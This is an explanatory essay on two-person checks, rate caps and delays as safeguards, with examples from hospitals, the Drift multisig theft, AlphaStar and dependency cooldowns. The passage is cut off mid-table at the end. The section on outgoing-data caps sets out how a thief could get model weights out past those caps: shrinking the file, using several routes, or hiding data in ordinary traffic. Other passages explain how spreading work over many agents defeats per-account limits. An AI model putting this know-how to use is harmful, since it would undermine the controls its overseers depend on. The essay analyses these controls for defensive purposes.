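Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) tested whether this works. Observers on nine wards of a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

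The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses skipped or left unfinished 6.5 per cent of these checks, and only 36, or 1 per cent, were independent. The other 92.5 per cent were what researchers call primed checks, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking whether it was right.

The required double-checks had no significant effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the plausible range was from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to determine whether independent checks would have done better. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

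Nurses also chose to check 416 doses that did not require it, and the odds of an error in those doses were 29 per cent lower. They may have asked for help when a dose looked doubtful and then paid more attention. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful anyway.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 single-checked doses and 2.12 per 1,000 double-checked ones. The second nurse in effect caught about three errors in ten, far fewer than the 99 in 100 that a nurse who independently missed only 1 per cent would have caught.

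Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, agreed that good studies were lacking but still favoured independent checks for selected medicines.

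Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse as practical reasons nurses don't always double-check. They also note that each nurse may leave the responsibility to the other, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse explained why she saw no need to repeat the whole check: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

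### Two officials and one bribe

The second person may also be willing to do wrong. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people play a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners. A briber could send money to an official, who received three times the amount. The official could refuse it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4, and cost outsiders 24.

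In some groups two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice won, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25 per cent of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47 per cent of the time when each received the full bribe and 42 per cent when they split it. If two officials had each agreed independently a quarter of the time, about 6 per cent of deals would have succeeded. Schickora concluded from the participants' choices and messages that pairs were better at working out how to earn more over ten rounds, and that arguments about the harm to outsiders lost influence.

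In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) tested whether pairs of officials respond differently to bribes when they can chat. Without a chat, each official accepted an offered bribe half the time and both accepted it 25 per cent of the time, as expected if they decided independently. With a chat, each accepted 52 per cent of the time, but both accepted 41 per cent of the time. Chatting also made it more likely that both would reject a bribe. Participants played for snacks rather than money.

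Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one*, tested the rule in a bribery game. They applied it to the people paying the bribe, who could not talk to each other. The rule made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

Players in these games had little to lose, whereas a real official who suggests taking a bribe risks prison if a colleague reports it. The results are still a reason to change who works together. Schickora notes that anti-corruption guidance often recommends staff rotation alongside the two-person rule.

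### Drift, April 2026

Drift is a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council controlled its settings through a multisig that let any two members make a change with immediate effect. On 1 April 2026, attackers used two members' signatures to take control and withdraw about $285 million, according to *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain security firm BlockSec.

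Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* reports that from autumn 2025 the attackers built up false identities and, in several countries, met people who worked on Drift. They then got two council members to sign transactions that handed over control of the service, so they did not need to steal anyone's key. The signers probably thought the transactions were routine, though the published accounts do not show exactly what was on their screens.

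A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, as Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains. A durable nonce replaces the expiring part with a stored value, so the signature stays valid until someone changes that value. Exchanges use durable nonces to sign transactions on offline computers. The feature let the Drift attackers collect signatures in advance and choose when to use them.

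| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attackers obtained funds to create a token called CVT, then traded it with themselves to give it a price near $1 |
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appeared, two of them linked to council members |
| 27 March | Drift changed the council's membership and moved to a new multisig, which made the earlier signatures useless |
| 30 March | By this date the attackers again had signatures from two of the five members |
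| 1 April, about 16:05 UTC | A minute after Drift made a routine test withdrawal, the attackers submitted both signed transactions and took control |
| 1 April, about 18:10 UTC | Drift publicly told users to stop depositing |

Once in control, the attackers made Drift accept CVT as security for loans, gave it a price feed that they controlled, and raised the withdrawal limits so high that they had no effect. c4lvin (2026) found in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* that a single transaction did all of this. The attackers then deposited about 785 million CVT, which Drift now valued at hundreds of millions of dollars, and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

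Having five signers made the attackers' job easier, since they could fool any two. Suppose each signer has an independent 20 per cent chance of falling for a trick. The chance of fooling two particular people is 4 per cent, but the chance of fooling at least two out of five is 26 per cent. Requiring three signatures would reduce the attackers' chance to about 6 per cent.

### What a delay would have added

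c4lvin recommends a timelock of at least 48 hours on changes like these. The handover of control, approved at 16:05 on Wednesday 1 April, could then not have taken effect until 16:05 on Friday. The other three council members would have had two days to notice it and try to cancel it, and depositors could have withdrawn their money.

The theft came nine days after the first durable nonce accounts linked to council members appeared, which is longer than many timelocks. That time didn't help Drift because neither the council nor the depositors knew that anyone had collected the signatures. A timelock, by contrast, starts counting when an approved change is public.

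A 48-hour delay would have helped only if somebody had noticed the pending change of administrator. Drift's public warning came two hours after the attack began, but by then hundreds of millions of dollars had visibly left, and a pending change attracts far less attention. c4lvin notes that the takeover and the changes to Drift's safeguards set off no real-time alert. The attackers were also following Drift's activity closely enough to strike a minute after a test withdrawal, so they could have started the delay on a quiet weekend. The Friday in this example was itself a holiday, Good Friday.

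BlockSec also recommends approvals that expire or that signers can revoke. The move to a new multisig on 27 March had the same effect as an expiry date, and it delayed the attackers by only about three days. An expiry rule would have made them repeat the deception, which they had already shown they could do.

Drift has since stopped its signers from using durable nonces, and Solana's developers have proposed removing the feature in May 2027 at the earliest (Brooks (2026), in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*).

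### Face matches and model weights

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies a two-person rule to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

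EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such software, so the exception could matter a great deal. According to the Act's preamble, the rule should not cause unnecessary delay, and it may be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically.

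Two officers could therefore confirm a match within seconds. If both see the software's confidence score, or the second sees the first one's answer, their check is much like a primed check by nurses. A police force could make the checks more independent by hiding the score and asking the second officer to pick the suspect out of several similar faces.

AI developers use the rule to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that its stronger security measures included two-party authorisation for access to weights. Under the system it described in 2023, no employee has standing access to the most sensitive systems. Someone who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time.

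This should stop an employee acting alone, or an intruder who has taken over one employee's account. The time limit also prevents anyone from saving an approval for weeks, as the attackers did at Drift. The rule is less effective if the colleague approves every familiar request without reading it, or if both people rely on the same AI assistant to tell them what the request would do. An intruder might also go through the servers that run the model, which already have the weights and don't need a colleague's permission to use them. So Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps the weights.

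## Caps on how fast an agent may act

Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is a rate cap. A rate cap lets each action through immediately, without approval, until the allowance runs out. Engineers have long put caps on websites and payment systems, and they also put them on AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task by taking one action after another.

### The token bucket

Many caps use a method called the token bucket. The system adds tokens to a bucket at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of b, and removes one for each action. When the bucket is empty, the system either refuses the next action or makes it wait for a token.

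During any period t, a program can spend only the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, and those that arrive in the meantime, which is rt. It can therefore take at most

b + rt

actions.

Suppose that one token arrives each second and the bucket holds 60. Over a long period, this limits a program to an average of 60 actions a minute. But a program that has been idle starts with a full bucket and can use all 60 tokens at once.

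| Time since the program started | Most actions possible | Average rate per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 61 | 3,660 |
| 10 seconds | 70 | 420 |
| 1 minute | 120 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 3,660 | 61 |

Designers often want to allow such bursts. A browser can send dozens of requests in a second to open a web page, then none for several minutes while the user reads it. Setting b to 1 prevents bursts by spacing the actions evenly, but it makes that page load more slowly.

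A simpler cap counts actions and resets the count every minute. It also allows bursts, since under a limit of 60 actions per minute, a program can take 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next.

The size of a token bucket adds to the possible loss. In Schwartau's example, a steady cap of $1,000 a minute limited the thief to about $9,200. With a token bucket that refilled at that rate and held $5,000, the thief could take about $14,200.

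### AlphaStar's bursts

AI researchers had to decide what counts as human speed when they built programs to play video games against professionals. In StarCraft II, two players build armies and direct many units at once, so a player who gives orders faster can win a battle with a weaker army. Players measure speed in actions per minute, and some earlier programs took tens of thousands of actions per minute.

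In matches played in December 2018 and announced the next month, AlphaStar, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. DeepMind had capped how many actions the program could take within each of four lengths of time. It based the caps on statistics from human players, and its software discarded any actions above them.

| Period | Cap, in actions per minute | Actions allowed in the period |
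|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

None of these caps applied to periods shorter than five seconds, so the program could in principle take all 50 actions allowed in five seconds during the first second, a rate of 3,000 a minute, and then pause for four.

In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind reported that the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Many viewers disagreed because they had seen it control units in battle in ways they thought no human could. Five days later, DeepMind added a note explaining that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, and that TLO's figure was high because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly.

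*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines what each player was doing at top speed. In its second game against the human player MaNa, AlphaStar was slower on average (180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270) and in their fastest five seconds (495 to 615). But MaNa peaked early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar peaked in a battle, when it was picking off the most vulnerable enemy units and disabling others.

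Korzekwa then measured bursts in 15 games between professionals. In combat, the players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 450 with useful orders. Six times, AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds without a misplaced click. He concluded that its speed had substantially influenced the result. He cautioned that he was not an expert on the game, had decided by eye which moments counted as combat, and had used a tool that could misplace events by a few seconds.

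Average action rates could not show whether AlphaStar played at human speed. AlphaStar's average was low partly because it did little in quiet periods, while the humans' averages included many keystrokes that achieved nothing.

### Twenty-two actions in five seconds

DeepMind set stricter limits for a later version of AlphaStar, with advice from TLO. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a software layer between the program and the game that allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The earlier limit was 50, though the two limits may not count actions in exactly the same way.

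The cap and the game count actions differently. DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar* (October 2019) explains that one action could include choosing a unit, giving it an order and picking a target, which the game's own counter might record as three actions. Moving the view to another part of the map also used up one of the 22, although the game does not count it.

The new cap still allowed a program to use all 22 actions in about a second by acting at every 45-millisecond step of the game. In practice, AlphaStar chose when to look at the game again and waited 370 milliseconds on average, which works out to about 13 actions in five seconds. It also took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. TLO said its control was excellent but not "on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve".

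Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public servers and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. This was a strong result, but weaker than beating two professionals ten games to none. Korzekwa, judging in September from games that players had shared online, doubted that the slower version would be favoured in a rematch with TLO. The cap may not be the only reason for the weaker result, because DeepMind had also restricted what the program could see and trained it to play all three of the game's races.

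Vinyals and colleagues also tested the cap on its own in a simplified setting, with one map and one pairing of races. Tightening the cap made the program much weaker, but loosening it also made the program weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting fast battles instead of learning a variety of strategies.

### OpenAI Five's reaction time

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the five-a-side team game Dota 2, had a delay on its reactions. It acted on every fourth frame of the game, which runs at 30 frames per second. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), OpenAI's Greg Brockman calculated that its original reaction time was 2.5 frames, or about 80 milliseconds, because it saw an event 1.5 frames late on average and could respond one frame later. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see.

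Before a match in August 2018, OpenAI raised its program's reaction time to 200 milliseconds. It reported no sign that the program played differently, and said the program's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the delay worked in the final version. The program received frames in bundles of four, and a surprising event could come at any point in a bundle. The game ran for four more frames while the program worked out its response. The response therefore took effect five to eight frames after the event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. The design also saved computing time, because neither the game nor the program had to wait for the other.

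With this delay, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against members of the public, although Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins. Both teams chose from only 17 of the game's 117 characters. The program could also see everything visible to its team at once, while a person has to click around the map.

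With the longer delay, the program still acted every fourth frame, which allows 450 actions a minute for each of its five characters, but each action was based on slightly older information. AlphaStar's cap of 22 actions, by contrast, directly limited how many orders it could give in a battle.

### A challenge for 2026

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, his company xAI's AI model, play the best human team at League of Legends, another five-a-side game. According to GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*, the model would have to watch the screen through a camera, with "reaction latency and click rate no faster than human". The world champions, T1, accepted, and in December their leader, who plays as Faker, said he believed they could win, according to Outlook Respawn's *Faker confident that T1 can beat Musk's Grok 5 AI in 2026*. The match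 does not appear to have taken place by the end of November 2026.

Musk's condition does not specify the period over which to measure the click rate or which human to use for comparison, the same questions that divided people over AlphaStar. In *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Sheep Esports interpreted the limit as average human ability, which would make Grok 5 far slower than any T1 player.

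### Limits on requests and spending

Most AI agents reach other companies' services through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. Providers limit how many requests a program can send in a given period, which is called throttling. A program that exceeds the limit usually gets an error message and has to try again later.

| What the limit counts | What it mainly protects | What it can miss |
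|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | The provider's computers from overload | Deleting a database can count the same as reading one line of it |
| Amount of text that an AI model reads or writes | The provider's capacity | A very short instruction can do great harm |
| Money spent in a day or month | The account holder's budget | A harmful action may cost almost nothing |
| Requests from one internet address | The service from a flood of traffic | An attacker can use many addresses, and a whole office may share one |

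AI model providers measure text in pieces of words, also called tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens in a bucket.

These limits were mostly designed to share out computing power and control bills, so they track harm only loosely. A company worried about an agent's mistakes would do better to count what can cause harm, such as files deleted, emails sent to strangers or dollars paid out. It could allow thousands of read requests an hour but only five deletions.

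A throttled program may also go unnoticed. Well-written software waits and tries again when it hits a limit, so an agent can carry on for days at the highest permitted rate. The cap gives people more time to intervene only if someone finds out that the agent has reached it, for example through an automatic alert.

Spending limits vary in a similar way. Some only warn the account holder when spending passes a set amount. Others block further requests, which caps the bill but may stop useful work halfway through.

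### A thousand agents

A cap on each account works badly when one person can spread the work over many accounts. If a service allows each account 60 requests a minute, 1,000 agents with an account each can send 60,000 a minute without any of them exceeding the limit.

If there are N agents, each with its own bucket, together they can take up to

N(b + rt)

actions in time t. With a bucket of 60 tokens, a refill of 60 a minute and ten minutes before anyone steps in, one agent can take 660 actions and 1,000 agents can take 660,000. The first 60,000 could come almost at once, because every agent starts with a full bucket.

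A shared cap limits how fast a group of agents can act in total. A company can impose one on agents it runs itself by sending all their requests through one account. But if 1,000 agents share 60 requests a minute, each gets a turn about once every 17 minutes, and one busy agent can use up the others' allowance. Raising the cap lets legitimate work go faster, but it also increases the damage the agents could do.

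An outside service may not know that 1,000 accounts belong to the same person. It can make accounts harder to open by asking for a payment card or proof of identity. It can also put the cap on whatever needs protecting, for example by letting a database accept only 100 deletions an hour in total. But then an attacker can use up the allowance and block everyone else.

### Outgoing data and stolen model weights

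A cap on outgoing data works unusually well for protecting the weights of a large AI model, because a thief would have to move so much data. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the company's limits on outgoing data "preliminary". Many of the company's other new measures followed common practice elsewhere, but it called these limits more unusual and experimental.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. The time needed to copy them out is their size divided by the transfer speed.

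| Speed limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1,250 megabytes a second (a fast network link with no cap) | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |

If outgoing data is capped at 10 megabytes a second, an automatic alarm that detects the unusual traffic would give security staff most of a day to find and block it. A company that relied on people in the office could still be too late, because a theft that began at 5 p.m. on Friday would finish before 9 p.m. on Saturday.

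Anthropic said that it expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into most of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a shorter announcement, says that setting the limits forced the company to learn how data normally leaves its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. The report also says that the company may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits are a step towards this.

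The text a model sends to customers is tiny by comparison. A 500-word answer is about three kilobytes, so 10 megabytes a second would carry more than 3,000 answers every second. A company can therefore cap outgoing data tightly without slowing its service much, at least while customers mostly want text.

A thief could shorten the 28 hours by storing each weight with fewer digits, which might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and cut the copying time to seven hours. A thief who found ten separate routes out, each with its own cap, could copy the full file in less than three hours, just as 1,000 accounts can defeat a cap on each account. A thief willing to take weeks could hide the data in ordinary traffic and never set off an alarm. Companies also have legitimate reasons to move weights quickly, such as sending them to another data centre, and each exception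 is a possible route for a thief. Anthropic listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among the work still to do.

The cap also does not protect small secrets. A password or a description of a new training method would pass through in a fraction of a second.

### Limiting the damage before anyone reacts

Suppose a faulty program at a shop starts issuing 600 mistaken $50 refunds a minute. Staff find out and stop it 30 minutes after the first refund reaches a customer.

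| Control | Wrong refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | $900,000 |
| One-hour delay, and nobody reads the queue | 18,000 | $900,000 |
| One-hour delay, and someone reads the queue in time | 0 | $0 |
| Cap of 10 a minute, with a bucket of 10 | 310 | $15,500 |

A fixed delay postpones the refunds without reducing their number. It can prevent the whole loss, but only if someone checks the queue. The cap always lets some wrong refunds through, but it limits the loss even if the first sign of trouble is a customer complaint.

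A cap works this way only when the harm builds up over many actions. If a single action can delete the company's records, a cap of 10 actions a minute is no protection, and someone has to review that action before it happens. Theft of model weights is different again, because half a model is of little use to a thief. In that case the cap delays the theft, and it fails completely if all the data gets out.

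A cap can limit gradual losses like the theft at Drift, where the attackers took $285 million at about $24 million a minute. If withdrawals could not have exceeded $100,000 a minute, they would have taken at most $12.5 million by the time Drift warned its users. Since the attackers raised Drift's existing withdrawal limits, any increase to a cap like this would have to go through a timelock.

A cap of $100,000 a minute would also have applied to honest depositors taking out their money. At that rate, withdrawing $285 million takes almost two days.

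## How long a delay should be

Two days is a long time to keep honest depositors from their money, but an hour might not be enough to spot a thief. Whoever sets a delay has to weigh the problems each extra hour causes against the harm it is likely to prevent.

### The shortest delay that can work

A delay is useless if it ends before someone can find and block a harmful action. Suppose a company holds every change to its payment software before it takes effect. An alert takes an hour to reach an engineer. If she finds a fault, she needs 45 minutes to get a manager's agreement and 15 minutes to cancel the change. Those steps take two hours, so the delay has to be longer than that to leave her any time to examine the change. That time is harder to predict. She might find the fault in ten minutes or miss it for three days.

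### A formula for the best delay

A simple model needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that an action is harmful
- H, the cost of the harm if the action goes through
- c, the cost of each hour of delay
- r, the hours taken up by the fixed steps (two in the example)
- λ, the rate at which watchers find a fault while they are searching, so that they need 1/λ hours on average

If the delay is T hours, watchers have T − r hours to search. The chance that they miss a harmful action in that time is e^(−λ(T − r)). The expected cost, counting both the delay and the harm that still gets through, is

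C(T) = cT + pH e^(−λ(T − r)).

The cost of waiting grows by the same amount every hour. The expected harm shrinks, quickly at first and then slowly. The total is lowest when one more hour of delay would cost exactly as much as it saves, which is where the derivative of C(T) is zero:

c = λpH e^(−λ(T − r)).

Dividing by λpH, taking logarithms and solving for T gives the best delay:

T* = r + (1/λ) ln(pHλ / c).

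If pHλ is less than c, even the first hour of searching costs more than it saves, so the best delay is none. If pHλ is only slightly more than c, a delay can still lose money, because the fixed steps take r hours and find nothing. The last step is therefore to check that C(T*) is less than pH, the expected harm with no delay.

The derivation assumes that watchers search for all the available time, that cancelling a bad action prevents all the harm, and that nobody cancels a good one. It also assumes that every hour of delay is equally burdensome and that the chance of finding a fault in the next hour is constant. It leaves out attackers who adapt to the delay, as well as deterrence, which was probably part of what the pharmacy safes achieved.

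### What slow watching does

Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful and that a harmful one costs $1 million. With no delay, the expected harm is $1,000 per action. Each hour of delay costs $5, the fixed steps take two hours, and watchers need 12 hours on average to find a fault. Then

T* = 2 + 12 × ln(1,000 / (12 × 5)) = 2 + 12 × 2.81 ≈ 36 hours.

| Average time to find a fault | Best delay | Cost of waiting | Expected harm that remains | Total per action |
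|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 36 hours | $179 | $60 | $239 |
| 24 hours | 53 hours | $264 | $120 | $384 |
| 74 hours | 76 hours | $378 | $370 | $748 |
| 120 hours | 63 hours | $317 | $600 | $917 |
| 240 hours | None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best delay gets longer as watchers take longer to find a fault, up to about 76 hours when they need about 74 hours. If they need longer than that, the best delay gets shorter, and once they need more than about 172 hours, no delay is worth imposing.

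When harmful actions slip through, speeding up the watchers can save more than lengthening the delay. If watchers need 120 hours, even the best delay saves only $83 per action. Cutting their time to 12 hours, and shortening the delay to match, would save another $678 per action.

The formula's accuracy depends on the estimates of p and λ, which are hard to make for something new, such as an AI model that nobody has used yet. They are easier to make for software updates, because people have recorded how often a release turns out to be bad and how long others took to find out.

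### When to install a security patch

A security patch repairs a known flaw, but the patch itself may be faulty. The longer it has been out without complaints, the less likely it is to break anything. But attackers also have more time to use the flaw against anyone who has not installed the patch.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compared the two risks. They advise installing a patch as soon as

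The installation of a security patch should be delayed until the expected cost of installing it is no more than the expected cost of leaving the system unpatched. The expected cost of installing it is the cost of the installation itself, plus the chance that the patch is bad multiplied by the cost of recovering from a bad patch. The expected cost of leaving the system unpatched is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the cost of recovering from one.

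This rule gives the time when the two expected costs are equal, which may not be when their total is lowest. If waiting another day would still greatly reduce the risk of a bad patch and only slightly raise the risk of a break-in, it is worth waiting.

Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public database of security flaws to see how quickly bad patches come to light. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20. The median time before anyone announced a problem was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. Problems emerged noticeably more slowly after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the study recommended waiting until one of those two points to install a patch.

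Beattie and colleagues had only twenty bad patches to study, and said that more data would help show whether the two turning points were real. A 10-day wait would have missed at least half of the problems. The researchers could not measure the chance of a break-in, which varies by site, so the 10 and 30 days reflect only how fast people found bad patches.

The risk of a break-in has probably grown since Beattie and colleagues wrote. They relied on a 2001 study that found attacks peaked long after a patch came out, because most administrators were slow to install it. Savio assumes in *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* that attackers now start scanning the internet as soon as someone discloses a flaw. Heffner advises people to "patch yesterday" if attackers already know about a flaw.

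### Dependency cooldowns

A new release that does not fix a known flaw is a different case. Most programs depend on packages, pieces of code that other people publish on registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A developer's tools can install a new version minutes after its release, so an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can send malicious code to thousands of projects before anyone notices.

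In November 2025 the programmer William Woodruff proposed that everyone wait a few days before installing a new version, a practice he called a dependency cooldown. According to Willison (2025), Woodruff argued that cooldowns cost almost nothing and would stop most large attacks of this kind. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, reports that Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week.

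Some attacks are much shorter. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes one in August 2025 on Nx, a set of tools for building software. The attackers published their versions at 22:32 UTC, someone alerted npm at 02:44, and npm removed them within an hour. Thousands of developers had already lost passwords and other secrets. When attackers hijacked the popular package axios in March 2026, the malicious versions were available for about three hours. Heffner notes that the security company Socket flagged them within about six minutes. According to Datadog Security Labs, a one-day cooldown would have blocked them.

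Woodruff could study only attacks that somebody had caught, so his figures probably understate how long malicious code can stay hidden. Savio cites the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool, as an example of attacks that go undetected for weeks or months. The blogger insanitybit (2025) disputed Woodruff's claims that cooldowns are free and highly effective, and agreed only that they are easy.

Developers of the tools mostly sided with Woodruff. Between September 2025 and February 2026, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm, which all install JavaScript packages, added cooldown settings. Nesbitt (2026) found in *Package Manager Trends* that cooldowns had spread to more tools than any other feature over 16 weeks of that year. The length of the cooldowns varies widely.

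| Where the wait applies | Length |
|---|---|
| Automatic updates to extensions in Microsoft's VS Code editor | 2 hours |
| gem.coop, a server for Ruby packages (optional) | 48 hours |
| Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates | 3 days |
| Debian Linux, before a package moves to its testing version | 2 to 10 days |
| zizmor, a checker that warns about shorter waits | 7 days |
| Automatic upgrades proposed by the security company Snyk | 21 days |

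Projects that set their own delay usually choose seven days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had turned on a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays they set, 64.3 per cent were seven days. Of the 75 projects that turned on a cooldown purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automatic checker, and many of these may have copied the number the checker specified.

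### What a cooldown costs

Savio's model is close to the formula above, but the harm from delay comes from late security fixes. It assumes that a typical service learns of 25 flaws a year in the packages it uses and can install each fix within a day. An eight-day cooldown on every fix would raise its exposure from 25 days a year to 200. The model also assumes that a malicious release the service might install appears once every ten years. Under those assumptions, the cooldown prevents about one break-in every 69 years.

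An eight-day wait is worthwhile only if a break-in would do at least as much damage as about 12,000 days of exposure to a known flaw. Savio finds that one day is best for most services, 14 days for a company that looks after other people's money or identities, and 90 days where a break-in would be catastrophic.

Savio says that these inputs are guesses and that the 12,000 could easily be 6,000 or 30,000. The model also assumes that people find half of all malicious releases in half a day on average, another 30% in three days, and the rest in two months. If that is roughly right, the daily chance of detecting a release falls the longer it goes unnoticed, whereas the simple formula assumes that the chance stays constant. A malicious release that has survived for a week is probably one of the slow ones, and waiting another day is unlikely to expose it.

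Most of the harm from waiting in Savio's model disappears if security fixes can skip the wait. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced the three-day default in July, with an exemption for security updates. Nesbitt reports that Renovate, another update tool, and Hex, which installs Elixir packages, can also lift the wait when someone publishes a warning about the version in use. These exemptions make c much smaller, so the best delay is longer. Fixes that nobody has labelled as security fixes still have to wait.

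A cooldown also needs reliable release dates. The PHP package manager Composer did not get a cooldown until October 2026, partly because the release dates it had relied on came from the publisher. Shocm (2026) explains in *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* that an attacker could give a new release an old date and skip the wait. Nesbitt found a similar gap in Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions, which are reusable scripts. The cooldown counts from the date of the underlying code, so a script written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. Ruby's Bundler uses a date recorded by the registry, but Shibata (2026) says in *Cool down before you install* that Bundler lets a version through if the date is missing.

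### If everybody waits

Beattie and colleagues noted in a footnote that their advice "would become much less effective" if everyone followed it. Paterson objects to cooldowns for this reason in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. People who wait depend on others to install the malware first, get hurt and raise the alarm. Many of those others haven't chosen to take the risk, because they have never heard of the setting.

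Suppose that people who install new releases at once do all the detecting, and that it takes them 12 hours on average. If nine in ten of them start waiting and detection slows in proportion, the average becomes 120 hours. Under the formula, with the costs in the earlier example, the best delay then saves $83 per action instead of $761.

In a discussion of Paterson's essay, Woodruff agreed that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but said the work is done by companies that earn money by finding malware quickly, so they scan new packages without waiting for a victim. He said scanning firms had found the recent attacks on the tools Trivy and LiteLLM, although those attacks also had victims.

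This answer works well for attacks like the one on axios, which Socket flagged within minutes. If scanners do the detecting, λ does not depend on how many people wait. The answer is weaker for malware that scanners miss. If everyone waited exactly seven days, nobody would run that malware during the first week, and everyone would then install it on the same day. Another participant in the discussion suggested randomly varying the wait between projects, so that some would install a release before others.

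Paterson would rather have the registry hold each new version for a few days before anyone can install it, as Debian does. Scanners could examine the version during the wait, and the package's owners would be notified that a release was pending, which could be valuable because in most of these attacks they have not authorised one. The wait would also protect people who had never changed a setting. Woodruff accepted that such a queue would be "more correct", but thought it much harder to arrange. Registries would need staff to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue, and their operators have been reluctant to take that on.

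### Seven days on a rollup

Optimistic rollups make users wait about a week to withdraw. Ethereum accepts their results unless somebody proves them wrong during a "challenge period". This form of silent consent works only if at least one honest watcher can submit the proof in time.

Checking an optimistic rollup's results takes hours rather than days. According to *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, by the rollup-rating organisation L2BEAT, the challenge period lasts a week to leave time to respond if an attacker blocks proof of a wrong result. Ethereum's validators decide which transactions to include, so an attacker who controlled most of the staked ether could keep the proof out until the period ended and then take the rollup's deposits. The same attacker could not take ether from an ordinary account, because that needs the owner's signature.

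L2BEAT divides the seven days as follows:

| Days | What has to happen |
|---|---|
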